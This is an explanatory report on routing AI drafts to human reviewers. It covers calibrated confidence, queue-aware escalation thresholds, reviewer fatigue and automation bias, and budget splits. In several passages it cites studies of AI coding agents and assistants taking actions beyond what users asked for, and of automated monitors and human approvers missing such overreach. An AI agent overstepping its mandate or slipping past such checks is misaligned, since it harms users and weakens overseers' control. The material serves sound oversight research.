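The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that drafts given an 80 per cent chance of being right are right 80 per cent of the time. A common way to get a confidence score is to have the AI answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, did this with 20 answers per question. When all 20 answers to a medical multiple-choice question agreed, a model with 4 billion parameters was right 79 per cent of the time and one with 0.6 billion was right 68 per cent. A company that treated full agreement as certainty would never send those answers to an expert.

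*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies an AI that hands difficult work to a stronger model instead of a person. It proves that the extra loss from bad hand-over decisions has a limit, which depends on how well calibrated the AI's confidence is, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer routing method. The worst cases are those where the AI is confident but wrong, because nothing triggers a hand-over.

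### Adding a queue

Escalating a draft makes customers wait. Suppose one engineer is on duty, each review takes 12 minutes, and every 12 minutes a customer waits costs the company $4 in goodwill. If the engineer is free, escalating a draft costs $25.37 plus $4 for the wait, or $29.37. If three drafts are already waiting, the customer waits 48 minutes, which costs $16 instead of $4. If four more drafts then arrive before the queue clears, each of those customers waits an extra 12 minutes, which adds another $16 and brings the total to $57.37. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, whose review prevents $42 of harm on average, is therefore worth escalating when the engineer is free, but not when three drafts are waiting and four more will follow.

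Saketos and colleagues turn this into a general rule. In their model, at most one question arrives per round, and the system either accepts the AI's answer or puts the question in a queue for an expert. A wrong answer costs c_e, a review costs c_exp, and each waiting question costs c_hold per round. In the version they tested, an expert finishes one question per round with probability μ. The best policy escalates if

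the AI's accuracy on such questions < 1 − M(b) / c_e

where M(b) is the full cost of escalating when b questions are already waiting. It includes the price of the review and the expected increase in all later costs, which one can calculate by working backwards from the final round. Saketos and colleagues prove that M(b) never falls as the queue grows, so the accuracy threshold never rises.

With an error cost of 1 and a review cost of 0.25, the threshold is 0.75 if experts review everything immediately. Now let waiting cost 0.03 per round and let μ be 0.35. A question that joins an empty queue waits (1 − 0.35)/0.35 = 1.86 rounds on average, which costs 0.056. The threshold is then at most 1 − 0.25 − 0.056 = 0.694. With b questions ahead of it, the expected wait is (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds, which gives the rest of this table:

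| Questions already waiting | Highest possible accuracy threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.09 |

These figures count only the question's own wait. If more questions will arrive behind it, the actual threshold is lower.

Saketos and colleagues measured the effect of ignoring the queue using regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given the AI's true accuracy at every confidence level from the start. With μ at 0.2, methods that ignored the queue had a full queue in 41 to 56 per cent of rounds, and their regret was more than 200 times that of the best method that took the queue into account. With μ at 1, no queue formed and the advantage disappeared. A company whose engineers are usually free can therefore use the basic rule.

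### The feedback trap

The company could learn the AI's accuracy at each confidence level from its own reviews, without paying for a separate test. But engineers review only the drafts that the system escalates, so nobody checks whether the accepted drafts were right.

Suppose the AI is right on 60 per cent of drafts at some confidence level, and drafts should go to an engineer when that figure is below 69 per cent. There is a 22 per cent chance that the first three drafts the engineer reviews are all correct. The system then estimates the accuracy at 100 per cent, stops escalating drafts at that confidence level, and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. If the first three are all wrong, the estimate is 0 per cent, but the system keeps escalating, so later reviews correct it.

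Saketos and colleagues saw this happen with a version of their method that used the plain average of past reviews. In one setting, they ran the experiment 100 times with the same model and data, and regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that escalated fewer questions had much higher regret.

Their remedy is to act on a cautious lower estimate of accuracy. If experts have finished n reviews at a confidence level and the AI was right on a share h of them, the lower estimate is the smallest accuracy q that satisfies

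n × [h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets measures how badly an accuracy of q would fit the reviews so far. Before each decision, the system updates these estimates with any new reviews. It then calculates the threshold for the current queue as if the lower estimates were true, and escalates the question if the question's estimate is below the threshold.

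With T = 100,000, the right-hand side is 13.96. After three right answers out of three, the lower estimate is only 1 per cent, so the system keeps sending cases to the expert. It takes 39 right answers in a row to lift the estimate above the threshold of 0.694. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time needs about 115 reviews to get there, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time needs about 1,840. Each mistaken review wastes about 0.06 in the 75 per cent case, compared with 0.21 in the 90 per cent case, because the AI's accuracy is closer to the threshold.

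Saketos and colleagues prove that if no accuracy is close to a threshold, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, T. In the worst case it grows roughly as √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels, and no method can do much better. Quadrupling the number of questions would then double total regret and halve the regret per question. But splitting each confidence level into four topics, such as routers and billing, could also double total regret.

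### Tests on three sets of questions

The experiments used GSM8K (school maths problems), NuminaMath (more maths problems) and MedMCQA (the medical questions). Each run had 100,000 questions, with costs of 1, 0.25 and 0.03, and μ set to 0.35. The table shows average regret over 100 runs. The "less cautious" variant raises the lower estimate faster, and "raw confidence" uses the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right.

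| Questions and model size | Cautious | Less cautious | Plain average | Raw confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| GSM8K, 0.6 billion | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| NuminaMath, 4 billion | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| NuminaMath, 0.6 billion | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| MedMCQA, 4 billion | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| MedMCQA, 0.6 billion | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

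Since a wrong answer counts as 1, a regret of 2,579 means 2,579 extra wrong answers in 100,000. On MedMCQA, trusting raw confidence produced 20 to 65 times the regret of the less cautious method and 14 to 26 times that of the original one. Accuracy on these questions barely varied with the score unless all 20 answers agreed, so the score was almost useless for choosing what to review.

On the maths questions, raw confidence was roughly right, and it beat the original cautious method in two of the four cases. With a third model, on NuminaMath, it was also ahead of the less cautious method after 100,000 questions, but behind after 200,000. Learning from scratch may use more human feedback than it saves if the AI's confidence is already well calibrated, but a company has to check the calibration to know whether it is.

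All three models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a leading model's confidence may behave quite differently. Answer keys also stood in for the experts, so the simulated experts were always right and always agreed.

### When reviewers are sometimes wrong

Missed errors distort the escalation rule less than they distort the estimate of the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong on 40 per cent of drafts and engineers catch 70 per cent of those errors. The engineers then find errors in 28 per cent of drafts, which understates how often the AI is wrong but equals the share of drafts that a review improves. The company needs that share to decide whether to buy a review, and should not multiply it by the catch rate again because it already includes it.

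Spoiled drafts are more dangerous because they can make harmful reviews look justified. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5 per cent of drafts, and engineers fix 70 per cent of those errors but spoil 6 per cent of the right drafts. In every hundred drafts, they fix 3.5 and ruin 5.7. They therefore change 9.2 per cent of drafts, which is above the 8.5 per cent that seems to justify a review. A system that counts every change as an AI error would keep sending them more drafts, and being cautious makes this worse. The company needs a few cases with known answers to find out how often its engineers' changes are improvements.

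A predictable mistake is easier to handle because the system can correct for it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a forecaster who tracks changes in temperature well but always predicts too high. The forecast may be worth buying only if the usual error is subtracted. Their method learns the correction while deciding which forecasts to buy, and allows for early corrections being poor. Otherwise, a useful expert can look too expensive, so the system stops consulting them and never learns the correction. On four test datasets, the method cost less than seven alternatives that used the experts' answers unchanged. It would suit an engineer who always underestimates repair times by 20 minutes, but it doesn't help much with someone who occasionally misreads a configuration.

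### Deciding what to review when demand changes

Social media companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) explains that platforms typically set two fixed thresholds for expected harm. They remove posts above the higher threshold, keep those below the lower one, and send the rest to a person.

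Choosing cases by how close their average harm is to the borderline can send reviewers to the wrong posts. Suppose every post of one kind does exactly 1 unit of harm. These posts are close to the borderline, but review adds nothing because the AI removes them all and is always right. In another kind, 75 per cent of posts do 10 units of harm and the rest bring 5 units of benefit. The AI removes these too, because they do 6.25 units of harm on average, which is far from the borderline. But this loses an average of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 units of benefit per post, which a reviewer could have saved. Limited review time should go to the second kind.

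Fixed thresholds also ignore changes in demand and staffing. On a busy day they send too many posts to the queue, and on a quiet day they leave reviewers idle. Lykouris and Weng instead admit a post to review if

weight × loss per period × number of periods people will see the post ≥ number of posts of that kind already waiting

The left-hand side is the loss that a review could avoid, and the queue length is a proxy for the delay that one more post would cause. With a weight of 0.03, a loss of 1.25 per period and 500 periods, the left-hand side is 18.75, so the system admits such a post if 18 or fewer are waiting. Reviewers then review the kind of post with the longest queue, adjusted for how long each kind takes to review. In a simulation where staffing dropped sharply for a fifth of the time, this rule performed close to an ideal benchmark, while rules that ignored the queue did much worse.

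This rule is simpler than the one from Saketos and colleagues because it doesn't calculate future costs, and it copes with demand that varies over time. It also offers a different way to escape the feedback trap. Lykouris and Weng simulated a case where one kind of post was harmful 95 per cent of the time but stayed visible only briefly. Another kind stayed visible ten times as long and always had the longer queue. Even with generous estimates of what a review was worth, reviewers never saw a post of the short-lived kind, and the AI never learned to remove it.

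Lykouris and Weng's solution is a separate queue that reviewers serve first. If the system still can't tell whether a kind of post is harmful on average, it puts a post of that kind in this queue, which holds at most one post at a time. Reviewing that post helps the system classify every later post of the same kind, a benefit that the ordinary rule leaves out. The network company could do the same with a new router by always keeping one draft about it next in line, even when engineers are busy with familiar products, until the company knows how good the AI's answers about that router are. Like Saketos and colleagues, Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers make no mistakes.

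### Choosing which engineer gets the case

If the company has several engineers on duty, it also has to decide who reviews each draft. Suppose Dina and Emil each have time for one more review. On a router question, Dina has a 95 per cent chance of being right and Emil has a 90 per cent chance. On a firewall question, Dina has a 90 per cent chance and Emil has a 60 per cent chance. If the router question arrives first and goes to Dina, the better engineer, Emil gets the firewall question, and the expected number of errors is 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. If Emil takes the router question and Dina takes the firewall question, the expected number falls to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20.

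In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) automate this for whole batches of cases. They train one model to predict how likely each expert is to be right on each case, and another to do the same for the AI. They give costly mistakes extra weight in training. A solver then finds the assignment with the highest total chance of being right, without exceeding anyone's workload limit. Earlier methods usually needed every expert's opinion on every training case, but this one needs only one opinion per case, which is what a company's records normally contain.

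Alves and colleagues tested the method on bank account applications, using an AI and nine simulated fraud analysts. They report that it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 per cent. Compared with assigning cases at random, the reduction ranged from about 1 to 19 per cent across six scenarios. In the scenario with the smallest reduction, the model couldn't predict which cases each analyst would get wrong.

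The method learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. The network company's four engineers each make 25 judgements a week, so each would need more than two years to produce that many. A small team is better off with a simple table of who is good at which topic.

Alves and colleagues also recommend occasionally giving each expert randomly chosen cases. If Dina gets all the hardest questions, her error rate will rise and she may look worse than Emil. The random cases allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's performance has changed. Alves and colleagues also advise against training the AI to neglect the cases that people normally handle, because it would then fail badly when those people are away.

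A company without suitable records can test its experts on old cases with known answers. Asking four engineers about 200 such cases would take 800 judgements and cost about $20,300. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert per case, which would cut the cost to $5,074 or less. The method keeps a list of assignment rules that still fit the evidence. For each case it picks one expert at random, and it is more likely to ask that expert when the remaining rules differ widely on whether the expert should get the case.

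Across ten datasets, the method reached similar accuracy with less than 40 per cent of the usual queries. Much of the saving comes from the limit of one query per case, which with 26 experts removes at least 96 per cent of queries. The experts were also artificially simple, since each was always right on one category and guessed on the rest. Real engineers differ less sharply, so telling them apart would probably take more cases.

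The company can also choose what information to buy for the reviewer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) compares every combination of expert and information source. Suppose a senior engineer costs $40 and leaves a 5 per cent chance of a $300 error, for an expected total of $55. A junior engineer costs $20 but leaves a 20 per cent chance of the same error, for an expected total of $80. If a $10 diagnostic report cuts the junior's chance of error to 5 per cent, the junior with the report has an expected total of $45 and is the best choice. If the company had compared the engineers without considering the report, it would have chosen the senior.

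### Setting and checking the threshold

The company should start by estimating the cost of a review and the cost of an error. For a review, it can use the $25.37 from the earlier example or, if engineers' time is scarcer than money, what that time would be worth on other work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, measures the cost of an error by the business lost when customers leave.

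The company then needs the AI's error rate at each level of confidence. A random sample from an earlier evaluation will do, as long as it includes drafts that looked safe. In this invented sample of 400 router drafts, a review catches 70 per cent of errors and each error costs $300:

| AI's confidence | Drafts | Wrong | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 200 | 4 | $4.20 |
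| 85–95% | 100 | 8 | $16.80 |
| 70–85% | 60 | 12 | $42.00 |
| Below 70% | 40 | 16 | $84.00 |

When an engineer is free and escalation costs $29.37, the company should escalate every draft below 85 per cent confidence, which is a quarter of all drafts. When three drafts are waiting and escalation costs $57.37, it should escalate only those below 70 per cent. Two or three such thresholds are enough for a small team. Before using them, the company can replay last month's questions in the order they arrived to see how long the queue would have grown.

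*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tests a range of escalation thresholds on 125 actions by AI agents. For each threshold, it reports the share of dangerous actions the AI lets through, the share of safe ones it escalates, the share of all actions it decides alone and the expected cost. It also simulates a reviewer who becomes unreliable beyond a certain caseload. Past that point, escalating more actions lowers the share of dangerous ones caught.

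A threshold that did best on one sample may have done so by luck, so the company should keep it fixed and test it on new cases. *READY or Not* does this with a one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases, and also reports the share of cases sent to review. Suppose the company tests the 85 per cent threshold on 400 new drafts and accepts 300 of them, of which 9 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3 per cent, but by this bound the true rate could be as high as 5.2 per cent, so the threshold fails if the company has promised its customers at most 5 per cent. *READY or Not* also compares escalation policies by the smallest share of cases each must send to review to reach the same target. This is fairer than comparing their error rates when one policy sends far more cases to people.

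Some AI agents decide for themselves when to ask for help, and *Act or Escalate?* describes how to test them. The tester varies the agent's expected accuracy and finds the level at which it escalates half the time. If an error costs 11.8 times as much as a review, that level should be 91.5 per cent. If the agent still acts alone most of the time at 80 per cent, the company should not let the agent set its own threshold.

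Once the system is running, the most informative drafts are those just below the confidence threshold. At an escalation cost of $29.37, reviewing these drafts breaks even when engineers correct about 10 per cent of them. If engineers correct only 2 per cent, the company is escalating too much. The average correction rate for all escalated drafts can hide this, because the obviously bad drafts raise it.

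The company also needs to check some of the drafts it accepts, or the feedback trap will stay hidden. If it answers 300 questions a week and accepts 225 of the drafts, it could check a random one in 15 of those later, for about $380 a week. Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time wastes capacity when demand changes. These checks avoid most of that problem because the customer already has the answer, so engineers can do them in quiet hours. At a 4 per cent error rate, three months of checks would find only about eight errors, enough to notice that the rate has doubled but too few to recalibrate every confidence level. Corrections from escalated drafts can serve as training data, but they can't make up for the missing errors in recalibration. After introducing a new model or product, the company should therefore draw a fresh random sample and set the threshold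 again.

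## Setting a review load that people can sustain

The examples of live review so far have assumed a fixed catch rate, with engineers noticing 70 per cent of wrong drafts whether they read five a day or fifty. Real reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they may also miss more after a long run of approvals. A company that sends its engineers more drafts can therefore lower the catch rate it was relying on.

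### How much reviewers miss

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, often ask a person for permission before running a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

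Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, who may have differed in other ways. The testers also risked nothing of their own, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making an automated check the default. Still, about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early in a session, so tiredness can explain only a small part of the problem.

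Medicine has a longer record of people dismissing computer warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts about their orders. Experts judged between 29 and 100 per cent of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are bad rather than that the clinicians are inattentive.

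Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the number of patients they saw in a year made no difference, and they didn't become less responsive to new reminders over time. This is evidence against the idea that people become less responsive simply because the total grows, although yearly totals can't show whether they tire over a single afternoon.

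### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Earlier studies by Wolfe and others, which the paper cites, found it in visual search tasks such as screening airport baggage.

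Even a rested reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible can show this effect. Suppose an engineer gives each draft a suspicion score. Right drafts average 0 and wrong ones average 2, and both kinds vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. If a share p of the drafts are wrong, the engineer makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting every draft that scores above

1 + ½ × ln((1 − p)/p)

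When half the drafts are wrong, this cut-off is 1 and the engineer catches 84 per cent of the errors. When 10 per cent are wrong, the cut-off rises to 2.1 and the catch rate falls to 46 per cent. The engineer then makes 7 mistakes per hundred drafts, compared with 16 at a cut-off of 1. But most of the 7 are missed errors, which cost the company far more than needless queries about good drafts. If a missed error costs nine times as much as a needless query, the best cut-off is 1 again. The company should therefore tell its engineers how the two costs compare, instead of just asking them to be accurate.

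Getting more opinions on each item doesn't necessarily help. In a test by Epping and colleagues at 10 per cent prevalence, combining seven students' answers on each image by majority vote led to even more missed cancerous cells than the average student had alone.

People do catch more wrong cases in some tests where such cases are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions and took 142 seconds to review the whole day, or about 8 seconds per action.

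Another result from the same study complicates this explanation. A second group of 44 people saw only ten actions that an automated check had flagged, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9 per cent, so a shorter list with a higher share of wrong actions didn't make them more careful. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but a company shouldn't assume that fewer cases will get closer attention.

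### Trusting a wrong answer

Reviewers also tend to accept an AI's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

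Training people to use AI doesn't remove the bias either. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. Those who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9 per cent on average, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Six cases in 75 minutes is a light load, so a cap on daily reviews won't solve this problem.

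A more specific check might catch errors that a generic one misses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident while missing hidden defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular work they were reviewing. The network company's engineers could make the same mistake by checking only whether a draft sounds right. Running the recommended command on a test router takes longer but can show that the answer is wrong.

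### A simulation of reviewer fatigue

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan simulates how fatigue could change the best number of cases to escalate. The data are 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should be blocked. A guard, which combines fixed rules with an AI model, gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer stops a dangerous action with probability

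r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If the reviewer's capacity, C, is 50, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 50 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per review, reaching 60 per cent after 70 reviews and 20 per cent after 90, where it stays.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
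|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 50, escalating 72 per cent of the 125 actions means 90 reviews, with an average reliability of about 82 per cent. Escalating all of them lowers the average to about 65 per cent. Each harmless action in the queue moves every later action back a place, so a dangerous one may reach the reviewer when reliability is lower.

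Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people. The result that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers behave this way. The paper also compares how three reviewers judged which actions are risky, but these reviewers were AI models playing cautious, pragmatic and strict personas. The curve also assumes that fresh reviewers catch 100 per cent, which is optimistic, since Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent early in their sessions.

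The result also depends on the order of the queue. Agents' requests arrive throughout the day, so the reviewer can't read the day's riskiest actions first. If that were possible, adding low-risk actions at the end wouldn't make the earlier reviews worse. Escalating everything would then be best, because even the most tired reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five.

### Turning the catch rate into a staffing plan

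The network company needs its own curve to set a cap. In this invented trial, 20 per cent of escalated drafts are wrong, each error costs $300, and ten reviews cost $254:

| Drafts per engineer per day | Catch rate over the day | Errors caught | Harm prevented by the last ten reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 1.5 | $450 |
| 20 | 70% | 2.8 | $390 |
| 30 | 50% | 3.0 | $60 |
| 40 | 30% | 2.4 | −$180 |

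The cap should be about 20 drafts per engineer. An engineer who reads 30 catches slightly more errors than one who reads 20, but the last ten reviews cost over four times as much as the harm they prevent. An engineer who reads 40 catches fewer errors than one who reads 20.

The number of engineers needed is the number of daily reviews divided by the cap, rounded up. Suppose demand has grown to 72 escalated drafts a day, and the company adds 8 drafts that it knows to be wrong, as a test. At 12 minutes each, the 80 reviews take 16 hours. Three engineers could finish them in less than six hours each, but each would read about 27 drafts, which is over the cap of 20. The company therefore needs all four engineers for four hours a day each. If each engineer had only two hours a day for reviews, each could review only 10 drafts, and the company would need eight engineers.

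*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and inserting known failures to measure how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the AI. These figures are useful warnings, but measuring the catch rate requires cases with known answers, because an engineer who approves 97 per cent of drafts may be careless or may be reviewing drafts that are nearly all correct.

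With 8 tests a day, the company collects 200 in five working weeks for about $5,100. If half are early in the day and half late, it can detect a fall in the catch rate from 70 per cent early to 50 per cent late, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. It can't draw conclusions about each engineer from one week's tests. The engineers should know that some drafts are tests, but not which ones. The system must stop any test draft they approve from reaching a customer.

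The test drafts should include errors that got past a reviewer, or that the company found later by checking accepted drafts. If the company uses only errors that engineers caught in the past, the test will be too easy.

Inserting errors can also change the catch rate being measured. In the example, it raises the share of wrong drafts from 20 to 28 per cent, which may make engineers more suspicious. Epping and colleagues tested a related effect with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. One image in three had a known answer, which people saw after responding. Among the other images, a fifth of the cells were cancerous. People missed fewer of these cancerous cells when half of the known images were cancerous than when a fifth were, but they also raised more false alarms. The company could use this effect by giving engineers feedback on its test drafts, as long as it also includes some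 correct test drafts and counts how often engineers reject them.

### When there are more cases than the cap allows

A cap can leave dangerous cases unread. Suppose one engineer is ill. The company drops the test drafts, but under the cap the other three can still read only 60 of the 72 real ones. The 72 drafts contain 14.4 errors on average. If the company leaves out the 12 safest-looking drafts and 10 per cent of those are wrong, the engineers see 13.2 errors and catch 9.2. If it instead raises the cap to 24 drafts each so that they read all 72, their catch rate falls to about 62 per cent and they catch 8.9. If it keeps the cap but the 12 unread drafts are as risky as the rest, they catch only 8.4. Keeping the cap therefore catches more errors in this example only if the company can tell which drafts are safer.

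People won't necessarily read everything without a cap either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, an option some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest answer when many people can do the work. The network company would need months to train a new engineer, so it has to reduce the number of drafts that need an engineer's review. In the meantime, it can hold an unread draft until the next day instead of sending it unchecked.

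Automated sorting can cut the load. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted a person. A second AI agent reviewed those 720 instead and rejected 7. The coding agent then found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent.

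Both companies sell coding agents and benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions. Their automated checks also miss some cases in which an agent goes too far. OpenAI's reviewer approved about 10 per cent of artificial test cases of this kind, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A company that relies on automated sorting therefore still needs to check a random sample of the cases the sorting lets through.

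Limiting what the AI can do avoids some reviews. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions needed no approval because they stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted set of files and tools where the agent could do little damage. One review of a whole plan can also replace many small approvals. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous. The network company could let its AI recommend only changes that a customer can easily undo, and leave the rest to engineers. Customers would wait longer for some answers, but a missed error would do less harm.

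## Dividing one budget among training, evaluation and live review

Training, evaluation and live review all reduce the harm from wrong answers, so a company can put them in one formula. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the three uses affect one another, and its dollar amounts are not recommendations.

### An illustrative model

Suppose the network company launches a second AI, this one for home customers, whose questions are simple enough that trained non-specialists can judge the answers. The company expects the AI to give 100,000 answers over the year. Each wrong answer that reaches a customer does $100 of harm, and the company has $40,000 for human judgements.

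A training label costs $2. After n labels, the AI's error rate is 0.02 + 1/√n, so 2,500 labels bring it to 4 per cent and 10,000 bring it to 3 per cent. No number of labels gets it below 2 per cent.

In live review, software flags 5 per cent of the answers, and these contain half of the errors. A reviewer reads a flagged answer for $4 and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Reviewing all 5,000 costs $20,000 and stops 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of all errors. The harm that remains is then

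100,000 × $100 × 0.6 × error rate = $6 million × error rate

Evaluation helps the company choose between two versions of the AI trained on the same labels. The gap between their error rates is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. People judge both versions' answers to m questions, at $4 per question. The difference between the two versions' results on a single question has a variance of 0.05.

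A company that picked a version at random would get the average of the two error rates. A perfect choice would beat that by half the gap. The average size of the gap is 0.01 × √(2/π) = 0.00798, so a perfect choice lowers the error rate by 0.00399, which is worth $23,937. A real test gets only part of this. The true gap has a variance of 0.0001 and the test adds an error with a variance of 0.05/m, so the part it gets is √(0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.05/m)). This simplifies to

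value of evaluation = $23,937 × √(m / (m + 500))

With 500 questions the company gets 71 per cent of the possible benefit, and with 1,500 it gets 87 per cent.

### The best split

Start by paying for all the flagged answers to be reviewed, which leaves $20,000. Differentiating the two formulas gives the harm that the next dollar prevents:

training: $1,500,000 / n^1.5

evaluation: $1,496,000 / (√m × (m + 500)^1.5)

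By the equal-marginal-value rule, the next dollar should prevent as much harm when spent on training labels as on evaluation questions. Total spending, 2n + 4m, should equal $20,000. Both conditions hold at about 8,860 training labels ($17,730) and 568 evaluation questions ($2,270), where the next dollar spent on either prevents about $1.80 of harm.

Review is worth more than that. The error rate is now 2.8 per cent, and 28 per cent of flagged answers are wrong, so a $4 review of a flagged answer prevents about $22 of harm, or $5.54 per dollar. The only reason not to spend more on review is that reviewers have already read every flagged answer. Reviewing unflagged answers would prevent only 29 cents of harm per dollar, because 1.5 per cent of them are wrong.

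| Plan | Training | Evaluation | Review | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on training | $40,000 | $0 | $0 | $270,700 |
| Best plan without review | $35,300 | $4,700 | $0 | $241,900 |
| Equal split | $13,333 | $13,333 | $13,333 | $209,200 |
| Best plan without evaluation | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Best plan | $17,730 | $2,270 | $20,000 | $166,300 |

Leaving out review costs the company about $75,600. The exact split between training and evaluation matters much less. Spending $5,000 on evaluation instead of $2,270 would add about $2,800 of harm. With 568 questions, the company picks the better version only 76 per cent of the time, but when it picks the worse one, the two are usually almost equally good.

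### What happens when traffic grows

Now suppose the AI gives more answers and the budget stays at $40,000.

| Answers a year | Training | Evaluation | Review | Harm prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $17,730 | $2,270 | $20,000 | $1.80 |
| 300,000 | $24,100 | $3,200 | $12,700 | $5.20 |
| 1,000,000 | $35,300 | $4,700 | $0 | $10.66 |

If the AI will give a million answers, none of the budget goes to review, because a review improves only one answer, while a training label or choosing the better version improves every later answer. At 17,650 labels, one more label costs $2 and lowers the error rate by about 0.00002 percentage points. Over a million answers, this prevents 0.21 errors, or $21 of harm. Over 100,000 answers, it would prevent a tenth as much. Reviewing a flagged answer costs $4 and prevents about $19 of harm, regardless of the number of customers.

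In this model, the company should review every flagged answer at volumes up to about 145,000 answers a year, a gradually smaller share as volume rises to about 450,000, and none beyond that.

The model assumes that all flagged answers are equally risky, which exaggerates the result. Real confidence scores would separate them further, and the company should still review the riskiest. To find the cut-off, the company multiplies the price of a review by the shadow price and then applies the escalation rule. With 100,000 answers, a review is worth buying if the chance of an error is above 1.80 × $4 / (0.8 × $100) = 9 per cent. With a million answers, the cut-off is 53 per cent.

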